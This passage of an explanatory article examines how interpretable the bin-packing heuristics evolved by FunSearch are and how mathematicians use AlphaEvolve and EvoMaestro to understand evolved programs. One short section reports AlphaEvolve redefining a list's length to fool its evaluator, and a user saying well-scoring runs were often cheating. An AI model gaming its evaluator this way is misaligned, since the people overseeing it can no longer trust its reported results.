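| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The rule never chooses a bin where the item would leave 8 to 21 units, because an empty bin is always available and scores higher. Even the largest item leaves 50 units in an empty bin, which scores 0.99. The differences between the scores for gaps of 8 to 21 (0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98) therefore have no effect. Removing five of the code's ten conditions would not change any decision, as long as the last condition remains and gives 0.98 to every gap from 8 to 21.

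Herrmann and Pallez then smoothed the scores for small gaps, so that the tightest fit always wins. The result is a rule with two limits, 7 and 21, which takes three lines of Python:

```python
def priority(item, bins):
    gap = bins - item
    return np.where(gap <= 7, 100 - gap, np.where(gap > 21, 1, 0))
```

If at least one bin would have 7 or fewer units left after adding the item, the rule uses best fit among those bins. Otherwise, it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units left.

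The smoothing changes some decisions, because c12 treats gaps of 4 and 5 as equal and the new rule doesn't. On 1,000 instances of 500 items each, the two rules used the same number of bins 68.8% of the time and never differed by more than one. Both used about 2.0% fewer bins than best fit, a saving of roughly four bins on an instance whose items fill about 200.

The strategy works because no item is smaller than 20 units, so it helps to either fill a bin almost completely or leave room for another item. The benefit depends on having enough items to fill the bins left open. With fewer than 90 items, c12 did worse than best fit on average.

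### A short rule that needed experiments

FunSearch evolved c14 for bins of 100 units and items from a Weibull distribution. This is the formula that came last in the tests by Sim and colleagues. It takes only a few lines of code. For an item of size s, a bin with b units free and a capacity of c, it works as follows:

1. Give each bin the score (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.
2. Make the score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly.
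3. From each bin's score, subtract the score of the bin before it in the list.

After the first two steps, the behaviour is still clear. The formula almost always gives lower values to emptier bins, so once the signs change, an exact fit wins if there is one, and otherwise an empty bin does. The third step makes the choice depend on the order of the bins. Suppose an item of 50 arrives and the bins have 60, 70, 80 and 100 units free. After two steps their scores are −33.5, −20.0, −10.6 and −4.1, so the empty bin would win. The third step changes this, and swapping the first two bins changes it again:

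| Free space, in list order | Scores after the third step | Bin chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 80, 100 | −33.5, 13.5, 9.4, 6.5 | 70 units free |
| 70, 60, 80, 100 | −20.0, −13.5, 22.9, 6.5 | 80 units free |

Nothing about packing explains why the order should matter. Herrmann and Pallez say that at this step they could no longer understand the program from the code alone, and they turned to experiments.

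Herrmann and Pallez ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of worst fit, a hand-made rule that uses the partly filled bin with the most room. When neither rule opened a new bin, both usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit did not, typically when worst fit would have left less than about 20 units free. They concluded that c14 takes an exact fit if there is one, otherwise follows worst fit if that leaves more than about 20 units, and otherwise opens a new bin. This description is approximate, and c14 departs from it noticeably more than c12 does from its simplified version. The limit of about 20 appears nowhere in the code. Finding the pattern took scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments, and they describe only the successful rounds.

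They also examined the rule that EoH's developers evolved for the same items. It is less obscure than c14 because it looks only at the item and the bin's own free space, but they still found it largely hard to explain. Its comments can also mislead. One says that a term penalises large bins, but the code adds 0.8 to a bin's score if its free space is more than four times the item's size, and only 0.3 otherwise. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, so the term favours large bins.

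### One rule with two parameters

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that all these rules depend on the same strategy, which they wrote as a general rule with two parameters, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, use the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, consider the bins where it would leave at least b units, and choose among them by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

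The table shows the best settings for the two kinds of items that FunSearch had used, with average savings over 1,000 instances.

| Items | Step 2 uses | a | b | Saving over best fit | Saving over FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 units, all sizes equally likely | First fit | 5 | 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% (c12) |
| Weibull | Worst fit | 1 | 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% (c14) |

The new rule therefore clearly beats c12 and roughly matches c14. Its settings appear to have been tuned on the same instances used to test it, which would slightly inflate its results, but two parameters leave little room for overfitting. Several other pairs of values did about as well, so the choice of 24 rather than 23 for b needs no special explanation. All the experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop.

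With other item sizes and bin capacities, the best version of the rule beat every evolved and hand-made rule in the comparison. That test was less fair, because Herrmann and Pallez chose new values of a and b each time but left the evolved rules unchanged. They point out that their rule with fixed values is just as specialised as c12. The strategy carries over to new items, and anyone who understands it can retune a and b.

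Someone who understands the strategy can also predict where it will fail. If every item is smaller than b, the rule can leave about b units unused in each bin of capacity c, so it may need c/(c − b) times as many bins as the best packing. With c = 150 and b = 24, that is 19% more bins.

### Short code, readable code and explained success

c14 is short and each step is simple arithmetic, so anyone can calculate which bin it will choose from a given list, but readers could not work out its overall strategy without experiments. c12 is 25 lines long, but a careful reader can work out its strategy in a few minutes. A limit on length would have favoured c14, even though it is harder to understand. It would also have favoured the less clear program in the cap set work, where the longer of two functions was clearer.

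A reader can also follow a program without knowing why it succeeds, as with Google's scheduling rule. The reason c12 beats best fit lies in the item sizes, so shortening or tidying the code could not reveal it, but a comment could.

| Rule | Length | How readers learned its strategy | Whether they can explain its success |
|---|---|---|---|
| c12 | 25 lines | From the code | Yes, given the smallest item size |
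| c14 | A few lines | Mostly from experiments | Roughly, by analogy with c12 |
| Two-parameter rule | A few lines | People wrote it from the strategy | Yes, given the item sizes |

Part of the disagreement is about the word "interpretable". Romera-Paredes and colleagues ask whether a program is easier to understand than a list of numbers, and c14 arguably is. Herrmann and Pallez start from a definition by Kim and colleagues, under which a user must be able to predict a method's results correctly and efficiently, and ask whether a reader of the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit. Some hand-made rules would also fail this demanding standard. For example, few people could tell from best fit's single line how much better it packs than first fit.

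FunSearch's defenders can reply that readable code made the simpler rule possible. The limits of 7 and 21 come directly from the thresholds in c12. Even with c14, Herrmann and Pallez got the idea of comparing it with worst fit from the formula, which favours emptier bins. They say that their analysis was no different from studying a black box, but a neural network would not have given them that lead. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also described the main idea already in 2023, noting that several evolved rules use the tightest bin only when the fit is very close, and so avoid leaving small gaps that nothing is likely to fill.

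Herrmann and Pallez accept that their work resembles the process FunSearch's developers had in mind, in which the system proposes a program and researchers look for useful features in it. But they argue that just knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find one, and that this kind of help isn't insight. Both points can be true, since the code of c12 contained a usable idea, while c14 mainly showed that a better rule existed.

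Herrmann and Pallez also argue that other researchers would have reused the ideas if the rules were easy to interpret. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper and 91 of those mentioned bin packing, but they found none that built on the evolved rules. This is weak evidence because, by their own account, nobody seems to have studied these particular packing problems before FunSearch, so other researchers may just not have been interested. Their critique also covers only bin packing, not the cap set examples.

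### How mathematicians use AlphaEvolve's programs

AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands of programs in a run, many of them thousands of lines long. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. Some were proficient in Python and others rarely wrote code.

The mathematicians seldom judged a run by reading its programs. They first checked the chart of scores to see whether the search was still making large improvements or only tiny ones that might be due to chance. They then looked at the mathematical objects the programs had built and at pictures of those objects. The interface also offered short summaries written by a language model, which were vague but helped users decide which programs to examine more closely.

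This way of working is enough when people only need a construction they can check, but it is less useful for learning a new method. One participant could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Others wanted to extract the idea behind a successful group of programs and apply it elsewhere. One let a search run longer partly to see whether simpler solutions would emerge. A preference for simple programs could have helped, but the study did not test one.

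Scores alone can also hide cheating. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve defined a new type of list and redefined its length, which fooled the evaluator. One user said that runs that seemed to be doing well were often cheating.

Bäuerle and colleagues developed the interface themselves, and their evidence comes from interviews, messages and usage records. They did not measure how well anyone understood a program. Several participants published papers based on their experiments, so people can make discoveries with AlphaEvolve without reading most of the code it produces.

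### Explaining code without shortening it

A language model can describe a long program for people who don't have time to read it. EvoMaestro, the tool by Liang and colleagues, includes a chat assistant that explains a program's strategy, compares two programs and attaches notes to particular lines. It also summarises the whole search and groups programs by the ideas behind them, using the model's descriptions of its edits.

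Twelve people, mostly graduate students, tried both EvoMaestro and the standard ShinkaEvolve interface. They spent 25 minutes with each interface and worked on a different search of about 50 programs each time. One search was for programs that plan drone flights, and the other was for programs that assign computing jobs to servers. Half of the participants started with EvoMaestro, and the researchers also varied which task went with which interface. The table gives median ratings on seven-point scales.

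| Question | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Could clearly see each program's algorithm (higher is better) | 6 | 5 |
| Could compare programs effectively (higher is better) | 6 | 5 |
| Overall workload (lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Own success at the task (lower is better) | 3 | 3 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. Participants gave the chat assistant a median rating of 7 for helping them understand code they would have struggled with alone. This was the highest rating of any feature, although one participant avoided the assistant because its answers were too long.

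Participants felt they understood more with EvoMaestro, but the ratings don't show whether they did. They had to describe the programs' strategies and find programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator, but the study doesn't report how many of their answers were correct. They also felt no more successful with EvoMaestro than without it. The two interfaces differed in layout and controls as well as explanations, so the better ratings can't be attributed to the chat assistant alone.

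A longer trial suggests that such explanations can be useful. A co-author of the EvoMaestro paper, who had given feedback during the tool's design, spent about 16 hours over seven days using it on a network-routing problem. He used the chat assistant to study the best program's algorithm and compare it with others. Then, without writing any code, he asked the system to combine that program's approach with a complementary one, which raised the score from about 44,500 to 45,000.

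Explanations can also be wrong, as Liang and colleagues warn. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) evolved scheduling rules for a simulated factory with genetic programming and had ChatGPT explain them in plain language. In the one report they print, ChatGPT says that a formula uses "slack and transport times". Slack is the spare time before a job's deadline, but the formula includes neither slack nor the deadline. It depends on transport time, processing times, queues and the number of operations left.

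The same report says that another formula balances waiting time, job weight and remaining work. The formula also contains a queue length minus itself, which is always zero, and a processing time divided by itself, which is always one, but the report mentions neither. Removing these terms first would leave less for the language model and the reader to misread. *EvoSpeak* says the explanations make the rules more transparent, but it reports no test with users.

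### Testing readers directly

None of these studies measured how well people understood evolved programs of different lengths. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on code complexity, which used random formulas or programs written by people. It is therefore unclear how much favouring shorter code makes evolved programs easier to understand.

The packing rules would make a good first experiment. Researchers could give separate groups c12, c14 and the two-parameter rule, each with and without a written explanation. They could time readers as they work out which bin the rule would choose, then ask what would happen if the items became much smaller. The first question tests whether readers can follow the code, and the second tests whether they know why the rule works. Comparing c12 with a version that omits its five unnecessary conditions would show the effect of length alone, because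 both versions make identical decisions.
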